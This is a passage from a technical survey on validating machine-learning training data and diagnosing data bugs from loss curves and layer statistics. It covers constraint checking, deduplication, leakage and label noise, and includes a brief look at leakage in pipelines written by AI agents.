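Here $M$ is a metric, $C$ is a column, and the two $\theta$s are the lower and upper limits. For "no duplicates", $M$ is the unique ratio and both limits are 1. For "at most 5% missing", $M$ is completeness, the share of cells with a value, and the limits are 0.95 and 1.

Deequ collects the metrics that the constraints need and computes as many as it can in a single pass over the data. For a growing dataset, it stores running totals so that it reads only the new rows. For completeness, for example, it stores only the number of filled cells and the number of rows. Engineers can also set two levels of alarm. In the video example, a new batch triggers a warning if its size is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four.

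TFDV keeps its expectations in a schema, a file that lists each column's type and permitted values. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue for treating data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm. TFDV can also compare a column with the same column in an earlier batch. One of its metrics is the largest change in any value's share,

$$\max_v |p(v) - p'(v)|.$$

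Tu and colleagues show a limit of 0.01 on this distance for a column of payment types. If cash rises from 40% to 42% of payments, the distance is 0.02 and the batch fails. That limit suits only large batches, because among 1,000 payments a 40% share varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance.

When a batch breaks a constraint, Deequ reports the constraint and the measured value. It doesn't repair anything, so somebody has to decide whether the data or the constraint is wrong. The language codes in one Amazon column once changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB". An engineer could convert the new codes, or accept them and convert the old ones, but leaving the mixture would split one language into two. According to Schelter and colleagues, teams that supply data can use Deequ to halt publication while they decide, so nobody downstream trains on the suspect batch.

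### Rules inferred from past data

A large company may have thousands of pipelines with hundreds of columns in each table, too many for anyone to write the rules by hand. Both systems can draft rules from existing data. If a column has no missing values in a sample, Deequ suggests a rule that forbids them. If a column has only a few distinct values, Deequ suggests a rule that allows only those values.

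Schelter and colleagues tried this on a table of 5,180 Twitter users, using Deequ to draft rules from 10% of the rows and testing them on the rest. Two rules failed. One left rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian off its list of allowed values, and the other wrongly required every user to have posted a different number of messages. A second model, which predicts from column names whether values are likely to be unique, would have removed the rule about messages, but also a correct rule about user names.

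Another rule passed the test but looks fragile. It required at least 28% of users to give a location, and 28.08% of users in the sample did. The sample had only about 518 users, so this percentage could easily shift by about two points by chance. Another batch of that size would break the rule roughly half the time even if nothing were wrong with the data.

People stop reading alarms that are often false. Suppose a company checks 100 columns in each of 1,000 pipelines every day. If 1% of checks on healthy data fail, engineers get about 1,000 false alarms a day and can easily miss a real fault among them. Lowering that rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 10 a day.

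Auto-Validate-by-History, a system by Tu and colleagues, records metrics from past runs of a pipeline and evaluates many possible constraints on them. It picks the combination that should catch the most faults while keeping the false-alarm rate under a limit the user chooses. If a pipeline has always produced 50 rows, one per US state, the row count makes an excellent constraint. If the row count varies a lot, the system looks for a steadier metric.

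With only a few days of history, the system relies on general results such as Chebyshev's inequality. This says that for any metric with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$P(|M - \mu| \geq k\sigma) \leq \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% then requires $k = 100$, which only an enormous error would exceed. If the metric roughly follows a bell curve, about 3.9 standard deviations are enough. In tests on 2,000 pipelines at Microsoft, the system clearly beat commercial tools and more than ten anomaly-detection methods. Its guarantee assumes that future healthy runs will resemble past ones, and the system treats a fault present since the first run as normal.

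*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) also presents a method meant to reduce false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, its precision, the share of alarms that point to a real fault, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. How much this helps depends on the earlier method's precision. If only one in ten alarms pointed to a real fault, doubling that to one in five would still leave most alarms false.

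More recent systems use a language model to write the rules, which makes it easy to produce many that are too strict. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a rule that latitude must lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279. In its system, a language model screens the draft rules and flags those that are too narrow or likely to break when valid data changes. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) draft rules from rows that contain errors. They keep a rule only if it runs, is correct, applies beyond the row it came from and adds something to the other rules.

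### Class counts

Counting the examples in each class takes one line of code and is worth repeating for the training, validation and test sets and for each source of data. Stanford DAWN's checklist gives the example of house prices sorted by postcode and split 80/10/10 without shuffling, which leaves no West Coast houses in the training set. If one class comes mostly from one source, a model may learn to recognise the source instead of the class. To test for this, the checklist suggests training a classifier to predict each example's source.

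Counting the examples in each class reveals a filter that has dropped most of one class, but not labels swapped between two classes in equal numbers, because 50 errors in each direction leave the totals unchanged.

### Exact and near duplicates

To find exact copies, a program first removes differences that don't matter, such as spacing in source code. It then computes each example's hash, a short number that is always the same for the same content, and groups examples with equal hashes.

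*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) applied this kind of matching to seven datasets that pair vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. It removed 22,767 repeated pairs, or 7.5% of the total. It then removed 180,241 pairs whose two versions were identical, including 94.36% of the pairs in Big-Vul. About 94% of Big-Vul's functions are labeled "non-vulnerable" because the security fix didn't change them, so most of its identical pairs are probably untouched functions. It is therefore useful to find out why copies exist before deleting them.

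Near copies need a measure of similarity. A common method uses shingles and MinHash:

1. Cut each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. "App crashes when I open the settings page" gives six three-word shingles, from "app crashes when" to "the settings page".
2. Define the similarity of two texts as the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together, $J = |A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. If a second report ends in "menu" instead of "page", the two share five of seven shingles, so $J \approx 0.71$.
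3. Turn every shingle into a random-looking number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number for each text. The smallest of all seven numbers is equally likely to come from any of the shingles. The two texts keep the same number only if it comes from one of the five they share, so the chance of a match is 5/7, which is exactly $J$.
4. Repeat this with, say, 128 different hash functions. The share of matches estimates $J$, in this case with a standard error of about 0.04.
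5. Divide the 128 numbers into 16 bands of eight, and compare only texts that agree on at least one whole band. This avoids comparing every pair, of which a million texts have about 500 billion.

With $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, the chance that two texts agree on at least one band is

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of eight numbers each, the chance that a pair is selected for checking is almost 100% at a similarity of 0.9, 67% at 0.71 and 0.1% at 0.3. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each would catch weaker matches but also select more unrelated pairs.

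This method misses paraphrases and functions that do the same job with different code. It can also match examples that should stay separate. A security fix usually changes only a few lines, so the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function are near copies that correctly have different labels. Croft and colleagues therefore counted near copies only when their labels agreed.

### Overlap between training and test data

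Once the copies are grouped, the overlap check finds groups with members on both sides of the split. Each of these groups should be assigned entirely to one side, as should related examples that aren't copies, such as several scans of one patient. Stanford DAWN points out that the right split depends on the intended use. If the model will make predictions about patients it already has records for, those patients can appear on both sides.

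There is good evidence that overlap inflates scores, but one published figure is wrong. Shah and colleagues write that the model tested by Croft and colleagues lost 65% of its performance when trained on clean data, and they attribute this to duplicates and wrong labels together. In the original paper, the 65% appears in the conclusion and refers only to wrong labels. It also doesn't match the paper's detailed results, where precision fell by 29%, 50% and 80% on three datasets. In that experiment, Croft and colleagues trained on the original labels, not clean data, and corrected only the labels of the test functions.

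They found that removing the shared duplicates lowered the Matthews coefficient by up to 82%, with the largest fall on D2A. The model then found about 5% of the vulnerable functions in D2A, down from 63%. But very few functions in D2A are unique, so the ones left for testing may have been unusually hard.

The effect was much smaller on Devign, where the coefficient fell from 0.284 to 0.244, and on Juliet, where it fell from 0.909 to 0.814. About 84% of Juliet's functions have copies, compared with 10% of Devign's, yet the coefficient fell proportionally more on Devign. The share of duplicates is therefore a poor guide to how much they inflate the score, and the only way to find out is to score the model again without them.

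### Features that give away the answer

A simple test for leaking columns is to predict the label from each column alone. If a column predicts the label almost perfectly, as the refund does, the next step is to check whether its value would be known at the time of prediction. When the company accepts a parcel, it knows the parcel's distance but not its refund.

The test misses leaks that appear only when columns are combined. In another example from Stanford DAWN, most X-rays of one grade of bone tumour show an arm. If nobody crops the images, a classifier can learn to recognise arms, even though no single pixel reveals the grade.

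Leakage can also come from the code that prepares the data. To rescale a column correctly, a pipeline computes the mean and standard deviation from the training rows and applies them to both sets:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}.$$

If a preprocessing step computes its parameters from all the rows, information from the test set enters training. This changes little for a large, clean table, but it can matter a great deal when the step uses the labels, for instance to select the columns that correlate best with them.

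*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage across 30 scientific fields. It also cites a program that analyses code without running it and recognises three kinds of leak with 92.9% accuracy: overlap between the sets, preprocessing that uses test data, and repeated use of the same test set. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings this kind of analysis into a code editor and suggests corrections. The software in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* is stricter, because it blocks any leaking step from running.

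### Leakage in pipelines written by AI agents

AI agents now write many of these pipelines, and they make the same mistake. *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) examined published code from AIDE and CatDB, two systems that use language models to write machine-learning pipelines. Both had produced scripts that joined the training and test data before preprocessing them, for example by rescaling columns or filling in missing values.

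The paper suggests that the models may have learned joint preprocessing from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The practice is common there and does entrants no harm, because they are trying to do well on one fixed test set.

Ovcharenko and colleagues point to three scripts from each system and describe their search as superficial. Six scripts are enough to show that the fault occurs, but not to estimate how often. Nobody seems to have published a rate since, and agents have improved a good deal. It is also unclear whether leakage has raised the scores of such agents on public benchmarks, because most benchmarks don't release the code.

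One remedy is to build the check into the agent that writes the code. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that extracts the preprocessing part of each script it writes and has a language model inspect that part for leakage. If the model finds any, the agent corrects the part before running the script. The agent also checks for data files that the script has ignored.

### The examples as the model receives them

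A later step can corrupt the data even if the stored files pass all the checks so far, so the last check examines a few batches as they enter the model. Printing their dimensions and their minimum, maximum and mean values would have revealed the images that were 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224. Converting the numbers back into text or pictures and viewing them beside their labels reveals wrong crops, garbled characters and labels shifted by one row.

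Suppose the range check never ran on the parcel table. After rescaling, the parcel in row 3 would have a weight of 2.24, and the other five training weights would all lie between −0.449 and −0.445. The model could barely distinguish a light parcel from a heavy one.

Looking at random examples is a weak test for rare faults. If one example in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Stanford DAWN recommends plotting the examples by properties such as brightness, file size or word count and inspecting the odd ones. It also recommends training a simple classifier on the raw and the processed data, on the grounds that processing should improve accuracy. Comparing the two is a sensible default, but it fails when a processing step removes a leak. For example, removing the lawyers' codes from the tobacco documents was right even though it lowered accuracy.

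### Wrong labels in well-formed data

If parcel 5 arrived a day late but a clerk recorded it as on time, the row would still pass every check above, because its weight and distance are plausible, it has no copy, and "No" is a permitted value. Schelter and colleagues make the same point about a product's colour. "Blue" is a valid entry even if the product is red, and only a comparison with the product would show the mistake.

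Contradictory labels on exact copies are a partial exception, since at least one of the labels is usually wrong. This check doesn't show which one, and sometimes both are correct. A quarter of the entries in Juliet have contradictory copies, mostly because the dataset includes helper functions that are dangerous only when they receive certain values. The check also finds very few errors. In Big-Vul, 99.9% of entries have no contradictory copy, although Croft and colleagues judged nearly half of the "vulnerable" labels they checked to be wrong.

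## How each kind of data bug changes the loss curve

The clerk's wrong entry for parcel 5 passes every check on the file, but it still affects training. For several kinds of data bug, you can predict with simple arithmetic where the loss will level off or how slowly it will fall. The losses below are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

### The loss floor under wrong labels

Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset flip at random. Nothing in the inputs tells a model which labels flipped, so the best it can do on new examples is to give the true class a probability of 80% every time. Its average loss is then

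$$L_{\min} = -0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

More confidence makes the loss worse. A model that gives the true class 99% loses almost nothing on the correct labels but 4.6 nats on each wrong one, which averages out at 0.93. For $K$ classes, with a share $\eta$ of wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the floor is

$$L_{\min} = -(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta) - \eta\ln\eta + \eta\ln(K-1).$$

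With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, this is 0.94.

Validation loss has the same floor as training loss if the same annotators labeled both sets. If somebody has cleaned the validation labels, the model that assigns 80% probability to the correct label has a validation loss of only $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$, less than half its training loss. A validation loss far below the training loss can therefore mean that the validation labels are cleaner than the training labels, although dropout can also cause this gap.

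The formula also gives an upper limit on random label noise. Flipping 5% of two-class labels adds about 0.20 nats to the loss. If nothing has leaked, a validation loss below 0.20 on labels from the same annotators therefore means that fewer than 5% of those labels are random flips.

### Memorising the wrong labels

A network can get below the floor on its training examples by memorising them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels. The loss took longer to start falling than with the true labels, but then fell quickly, and several networks reached zero training error. Test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A training loss near zero is therefore not evidence that the labels are related to the inputs.

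When only some labels are wrong, the network usually learns the correct pattern first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks for one epoch from 100 different starting points. The networks classified many real images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, whereas images of pure noise were all about equally hard. Memorisation alone would not make some real images so much easier than others, so Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorise.

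Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain this order through the gradient. Each example pulls on the model's output with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Take 100 examples of one class, 20 of them mislabelled:

| Probability given to the true class | Total pull of 80 correct labels | Total pull of 20 wrong labels |
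|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 95% | 4 | 19 |

At first, the correct labels pull on the network much more strongly than the wrong ones. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 80%, the two pulls cancel, which gives the same 0.50 loss floor as before. Features that all 100 examples share can't lower the loss any further, but details peculiar to one example, such as a stray mark on an image, still can. As the network uses those details, the pull from the correct examples fades and the pull from the wrong ones becomes stronger by comparison. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear model, so it isn't specific to deep networks.

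Later theory covers networks that learn their own features. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on simplified data. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every mislabelled example to its true class. In the second stage, it fits many of the wrong labels, and its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, the test error is at least 10%.

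Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how quickly a network memorises wrong labels. They changed a fixed share of the labels in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, to random wrong ones, then trained a small network on it for 200 epochs. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images at epoch 5. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 90% by epoch 44.

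| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

The network reached its best accuracy before it had memorised much, so someone who stopped training at epoch 5 would have lost little accuracy to the noise. At that point, its accuracy on the training labels, 20% of which were noisy, was 79%, close to the 80% that were correct. Training loss should fall more slowly near the floor and then drop below it, and validation loss should start to rise at about the same time.

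This pattern depends on the errors being random. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried systematic errors, giving every mislabelled digit the label of the next digit up. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images after one epoch, compared with 0.8% when the errors were random. The network had learned the mistake as part of the task, and if the validation labels contain the same mistake, the training and validation curves may both look normal.

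The order can also reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round like hours on a clock) with all the data in a single batch. At first, accuracy on the wrong labels rose faster than accuracy on the correct ones. They saw the same order on MNIST. This may not contradict the other results, because an epoch in a single batch is only one update. Baygorrea and Gomes made about 235 updates per epoch and measured only at the end of each epoch. Still, a high loss in the first few updates is a poor sign of a wrong label.

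Validation loss also rises in ordinary overfitting, when the labels are right but there are too few examples. Overlapping classes can also produce the loss floor. If 20% of parcels with identical records really arrive late, the best possible loss on them is again 0.50. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to inspect the training examples that still have a high loss at the best checkpoint, which may turn out to be mislabelled, rare or truly ambiguous.

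### Class imbalance and the early plateau

Now suppose that 95% of parcels arrive on time and 5% late, with every label correct. A model that ignores its inputs and always gives "late" a probability of 5% is 95% accurate if it predicts the likelier class. Its loss is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

The model only has to adjust the bias of its output to reach this point, so the overall loss drops quickly from 0.69 to about 0.20 and then flattens. By then, the loss is 0.05 for on-time parcels and 3.00 for late ones. The loss on late parcels has more than quadrupled while the overall curve has looked healthy.

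The cause is again a contest between gradients. At the start every example pulls equally hard, so the on-time parcels win by 19 to 1. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, work out when this harms the smaller class. Let $C$ be the size of the majority's gradient divided by that of the minority's, and $\alpha$ the angle between the two gradients. A small step lowers the minority's loss only if

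$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0.$$

If $C = 1$, this holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but if $C = 19$, it fails once the angle between them exceeds about 93 degrees. In their experiment with a 60:1 imbalance, the network soon recognised every majority example but no minority examples. It learned the minority only after the majority's gradient had shrunk.

Small batches make the problem worse. With a 95-to-5 class split, about one in five random batches of 32 examples contains none from the minority class. Francazi and colleagues found that the minority's gradient also varies more in direction from batch to batch, so scaling it up doesn't solve the problem unless the batches are large.

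*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) plots separate curves for the two classes in 30 imbalanced datasets. The minority class's loss mostly rose before it fell. The majority class's loss closely followed the overall loss, and its accuracy reached at least 99% within three epochs. The networks eventually fitted both classes almost perfectly in training but usually recognised fewer minority examples in the test data.

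The class ratio alone doesn't predict whether training will suffer. One dataset of network attacks had a ratio of 110 to 1, but its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same rate. A biological dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and only seven minority examples did badly, while a mammography dataset with a ratio of 42 to 1 and more minority examples avoided the early rise. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of minority examples, which seems plausible, although two datasets are too few to confirm it.

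Even when the network does start to learn the smaller class, the overall loss falls much less than the loss on that class. Halving the loss on late parcels from 3.0 to 1.5 lowers the overall loss only from 0.20 to about 0.12. An engineer therefore needs a separate curve for each class, on both the training and validation data.

A plateau at 0.20 can also come from labels that have shifted by one row, because the inputs then carry almost no information about the labels and the best the model can do is predict the class frequencies. Looking at inputs beside their labels will reveal the shift, but the common check of whether the model can memorise a small batch won't, since networks can memorise random labels too. Class overlap is harder to separate from imbalance, because changing the class proportions can also change the measured overlap, so *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors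 under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* sets out an experiment that varies the two separately and together. It reports no results yet.

### Missing scaling and slow convergence

Unscaled columns can make training very slow without changing the lowest loss the model can reach. For example, a linear model might have two uncorrelated input columns, both with mean zero, whose standard deviations are 1 and 100. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its curvature along each weight (how fast the slope changes as the weight changes) equals the variance of that weight's column, so the curvatures are 1 and 10,000.

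With learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a weight by a fixed factor:

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e_t.$$

The error shrinks only if $\eta\lambda$ lies between 0 and 2, so the wide column limits the learning rate to less than 0.0002. At a rate of 0.0001, the weight for the wide column is right after one step. The other weight's error shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes

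$$\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 46{,}000$$

steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. If both columns have the same standard deviation of 1, a learning rate of 1 corrects both weights in a single step.

Raising the learning rate to speed up learning of the slow weight doesn't work. At 0.0003, the factor for the wide column is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the error in its weight changes sign and doubles at every step. After ten steps, the error is 1,024 times as large, and its contribution to the loss is about a million times as large.

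At the safe learning rate, the loss curve can easily look converged when it isn't. If the two columns matter equally for the prediction, the first step removes half of the loss, and the next 1,000 steps remove only 18% of what is left. The validation curve has the same shape, because the model is fitting slowly and not overfitting.

A badly chosen learning rate can also cause slow training or divergence, even when the data is scaled correctly. The quickest way to tell whether scaling is the cause is to print the mean and standard deviation of each column as it enters the model, then rescale and rerun. The mean matters because a column whose values are far from zero also gives the loss high curvature, even if those values hardly vary.

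Modern optimisers can hide this fault. Adam, for example, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which removes much of the difference between these two columns. Shah and colleagues link poor scaling in deeper networks to vanishing or exploding gradients, which may be clearer in measurements of individual layers than in the loss.

### Duplicates and repeated text

An example that appears 100 times in the training set counts 100 times in the training loss. If 999 other examples appear once each, it makes up about 9% of the set. Memorising it lowers the average training loss noticeably but barely helps the model on other examples.

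Developers usually train small classifiers on the whole dataset repeatedly, but they have traditionally trained language models for about one pass over a very large corpus. Repetition in language-model training may therefore be deliberate or caused by a fault in the data loader. In either case, training loss keeps falling, while validation loss falls to a minimum and then rises.

When validation loss stops falling and starts to rise depends on the amount of text, the size of the model and the training recipe. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one) and found the lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. Larger models reached this minimum sooner. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the later rise, so part of it seems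 to come from random differences between models.

Validation loss can start rising earlier when there is less text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a single run on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages. For a model with 336 million weights, validation loss was lowest, at 4.89, just before the fifth epoch and had reached 7.61 by epoch 32, a rise far too large to be noise. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the minimum came at epoch 16 of 100. Repeating the data only a few times is much safer. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation losses fell throughout training with four passes over the data, but with 128 passes, models trained mostly on next-word prediction clearly overfit.

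Repeating only part of a corpus is closer to a typical duplicate bug, and its effect on the curve is much smaller. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of all training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. When many documents are each repeated a few times, they are almost like fresh text. When a tiny set is repeated thousands of times, memorising it takes little of the model's capacity. At an intermediate number of repeats, the model can still memorise the set, but doing so takes more capacity.

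For a model with 344 million weights, the worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. Across all the model sizes and training lengths tested, the worst repeat count raised the final loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. On a loss of about 3 nats, a 3% rise is only 0.09 nats, which nobody would notice without a clean run for comparison. But the 344-million-weight model did only as well as a clean run with an estimated 67% of the computation. That estimate rests on a curve through six clean runs, so the 67% figure is less certain than the existence of a peak.

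A model can keep improving at its task after its validation loss starts to rise. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, a five-epoch fine-tuning run had its lowest validation loss after the first epoch, but scores for the overlap between its answers and reference answers peaked after the second or third epoch and then fell sharply. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that the performance of models that fill in masked words also typically declined long after their validation loss began to rise. Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence even when the most likely answer is still right, so it is sensible to check the task score before discarding a checkpoint.

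Wrong labels and repeated data both make the validation loss rise while the training loss falls. An engineer can tell the two bugs apart by removing the copies and training again for the same number of steps on unique data. If the validation loss still starts rising at the same point, the copies were probably not the main cause.

### Leakage and curves that look too good

Leakage lowers the best possible loss, which depends on how uncertain the label is once the model has seen the inputs. The refund column reveals whether a parcel was late, which leaves no uncertainty about the label. The training and validation losses can then fall quickly to near zero and stay close together, so the run looks successful.

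When the rate of label noise is known, the validation loss can be used to check for leakage. If 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are randomly wrong, no model without leaked label information can have a validation loss below about 0.33 against the recorded labels. A loss of 0.10 would mean that the inputs or the split leak those labels, including the wrong ones.

Copies on both sides of the split have a different effect. If a share $s$ of the validation examples also appears in training, the measured loss is a mixture:

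$$L_{\text{val}} = (1-s)\,L_{\text{new}} + s\,L_{\text{copied}}.$$

If the share of validation pages copied from training pages is $s = 0.35$, roughly the rate of near-duplicates in the tobacco documents, and the loss is 1.00 on new pages and 0.05 on copies, the overall validation loss is 0.67. If the model then overfits, and the loss rises to 1.20 on new pages and falls to 0.01 on copies, the validation loss rises by only 0.12 instead of 0.20. With enough copies it might not rise at all, and a rule that stops training when validation loss rises would act too late.

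Published measurements of leakage mostly concern final scores, such as the steep fall on D2A after Croft and colleagues removed the shared copies.

A very low loss can also mean that the task is easy. Mustapha and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of iris species, too. Both classes reached 100% training accuracy within 20 epochs for every pair, and two of the three pairs reached 100% on the test data. Nothing had leaked, because the flowers' measurements separate those species cleanly. One can check for a leak by removing the most predictive column, or by making a new split that keeps related examples together, and seeing whether the loss rises to a more believable level. A large change doesn't prove there is a leak, because a legitimate column can be highly predictive.

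### Unshuffled data and saw-teeth

Suppose the sorted file of 10,000 images has ten equal classes. With batches of 100, each class fills ten batches in a row. During those ten steps the model learns to predict the current class whatever the image, and the loss falls. When the class changes, the loss jumps. If the model gives the new class a probability of 1%, the loss starts at 4.6, twice the 2.3 of uniform guessing. The loss therefore jumps every ten steps, and the pattern repeats every epoch. Validation after each epoch always comes just after training on the last class, so the model tends to predict that class too often.

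A properly shuffled run can also produce a sawtooth loss curve. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) describes a sharp drop in training loss at the start of each epoch, followed by a gradual rise, which is common with Adam and freshly shuffled data. This is probably because the model has had longer to forget the examples it sees late in an epoch. With a new random order every epoch, it last saw the first examples half an epoch ago on average, and the final ones one and a half epochs ago. The average gap returns to half an epoch when the next epoch starts, so the loss drops.

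Sorted classes cause upward jumps within the epoch, wherever the class changes, while reshuffling causes one downward jump at the epoch boundary. Keeping the same shuffled order for every epoch puts exactly one epoch between successive uses of each example, which should remove the harmless saw-tooth. Repeating a sorted order would not remove the jumps at class changes.

Poor ordering often does only modest harm. *LIRS* (2018), which presents a method for shuffling data on fast storage, reports test accuracy about 2–3% higher with shuffled data than without. Sorting a file strictly by class could reduce accuracy much more. Order can affect the loss even when the examples and the number of passes are identical. In an idealised problem from *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026), the training loss after many epochs is about 3.8 times as high when going through the data forwards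 and then backwards as when shuffling once and repeating that order.

### From the shape of a curve to the next test

Some faults produce none of these shapes. In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues made 1,832 faulty versions of a film-review classifier by changing single pieces of code in the program or its libraries. About 60% ran without any observable error, and most of those showed no significant change in accuracy. Faults in preprocessing had less visible effects than faults in building or training the model. Some of the changes may have been harmless, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often serious faults stay hidden.

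The shape of an abnormal loss curve narrows down the possible causes. The shapes below apply to whole runs of supervised training and next-word prediction. Isolated spikes in large language-model runs have additional causes, as do abnormal reward curves in reinforcement learning.

| Curve shape | Candidate causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss keeps falling while validation loss turns upwards | Random label noise, repeated data, too few examples | Read the training examples with the highest loss at the best checkpoint, then remove copies and retrain |
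| Both losses level off well above zero | Label noise in both sets, overlapping classes, missing information in the inputs | Have people relabel a sample without seeing the recorded labels |
| Loss drops quickly to the class-frequency level and stays there | Class imbalance, labels matched to the wrong inputs, learning rate too low | Plot each class separately and view inputs beside their labels, then raise the learning rate |
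| Fast fall followed by a very slow one, with divergence at a higher learning rate | Unscaled columns, unsuitable learning rate | Compare the columns' means and standard deviations, then rescale and rerun |
| Both losses fall quickly to near zero | Leakage, an easy task | Remove the most predictive column and make a new split that keeps related examples together |
| Validation loss stays well below training loss | Cleaner validation labels, dropout, easier or copied validation examples | Recompute the training loss with dropout off, then audit both sets of labels and search for copies |
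| Upward jumps at the same places in every epoch | Data sorted by class or source, one bad batch in a fixed order | Count the classes and sources in consecutive batches, then shuffle |
| One sharp drop at the start of each epoch, then a slow rise | Normal reshuffling with Adam, memorisation of repeated data | Keep one shuffled order for several epochs and watch the validation loss |
| Normal shape, but a slightly higher final loss than expected | Partial duplication, systematic label errors, a smaller model or dataset than intended | Train a small model on the current data and on a cleaned copy, with all other settings equal |

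## What gradients, weights and biases reveal about bad data

The training loss is one number for the whole network, so it can look normal while some layers train badly. Shah and colleagues looked for signs of bad data in the gradients, weights and biases of individual layers. Their study, published in its final version in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2025, covers three software development tasks, with two models and two datasets for each.

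| Data | Task | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Find functions that are vulnerable to attack | LineVul, CodeBERT | Devign, Big-Vul |
| Text | Find duplicate bug reports | DCCNN, a BERT-based classifier | Eclipse, Hadoop |
| Numeric | Predict which code changes will introduce a defect | DeepJIT, CodeBERTJIT | OpenStack, Qt |

DCCNN and DeepJIT are convolutional networks, which scan their input for short patterns. The other four are based on transformers, the architecture used in today's language models.

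Shah and colleagues trained each model in five conditions: clean data, wrong labels, class imbalance, concept drift and missing preprocessing. They took the clean and faulty datasets from earlier studies and removed the preprocessing steps themselves. To allow for random variation, they trained every combination of six models, two datasets and five conditions fifteen times, for a total of 900 runs.

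Shah's (2024) thesis, *Understanding the Challenges of Reproducing Deep Learning Bugs*, includes an earlier version of the work that used one model per type of data. The thesis reports five runs per setting instead of fifteen, but nearly all its percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits fifteen runs on each of two datasets.

### From layer statistics to symptoms

The study records nine statistics of each layer's gradients, weights and biases: mean, median, minimum, maximum, variance, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and sparsity (the share of values at or near zero). The clean runs provide a baseline for each statistic, and three rules identify departures from it.

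For weights and biases, the rule uses the Z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A value $x$ is an outlier if

$$|x - \mu| > 3\sigma.$$

For gradients, the study uses the same interquartile rule that Dapaah and Grabowski applied to outliers in tables. If the middle half of a layer's gradients lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the limits are −0.08 and 0.08. These limits suit gradients because a few huge values barely move them, whereas the same values would inflate $\sigma$ and escape detection under limits based on it.

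The last rule concerns the shape of a distribution:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{E[(x-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

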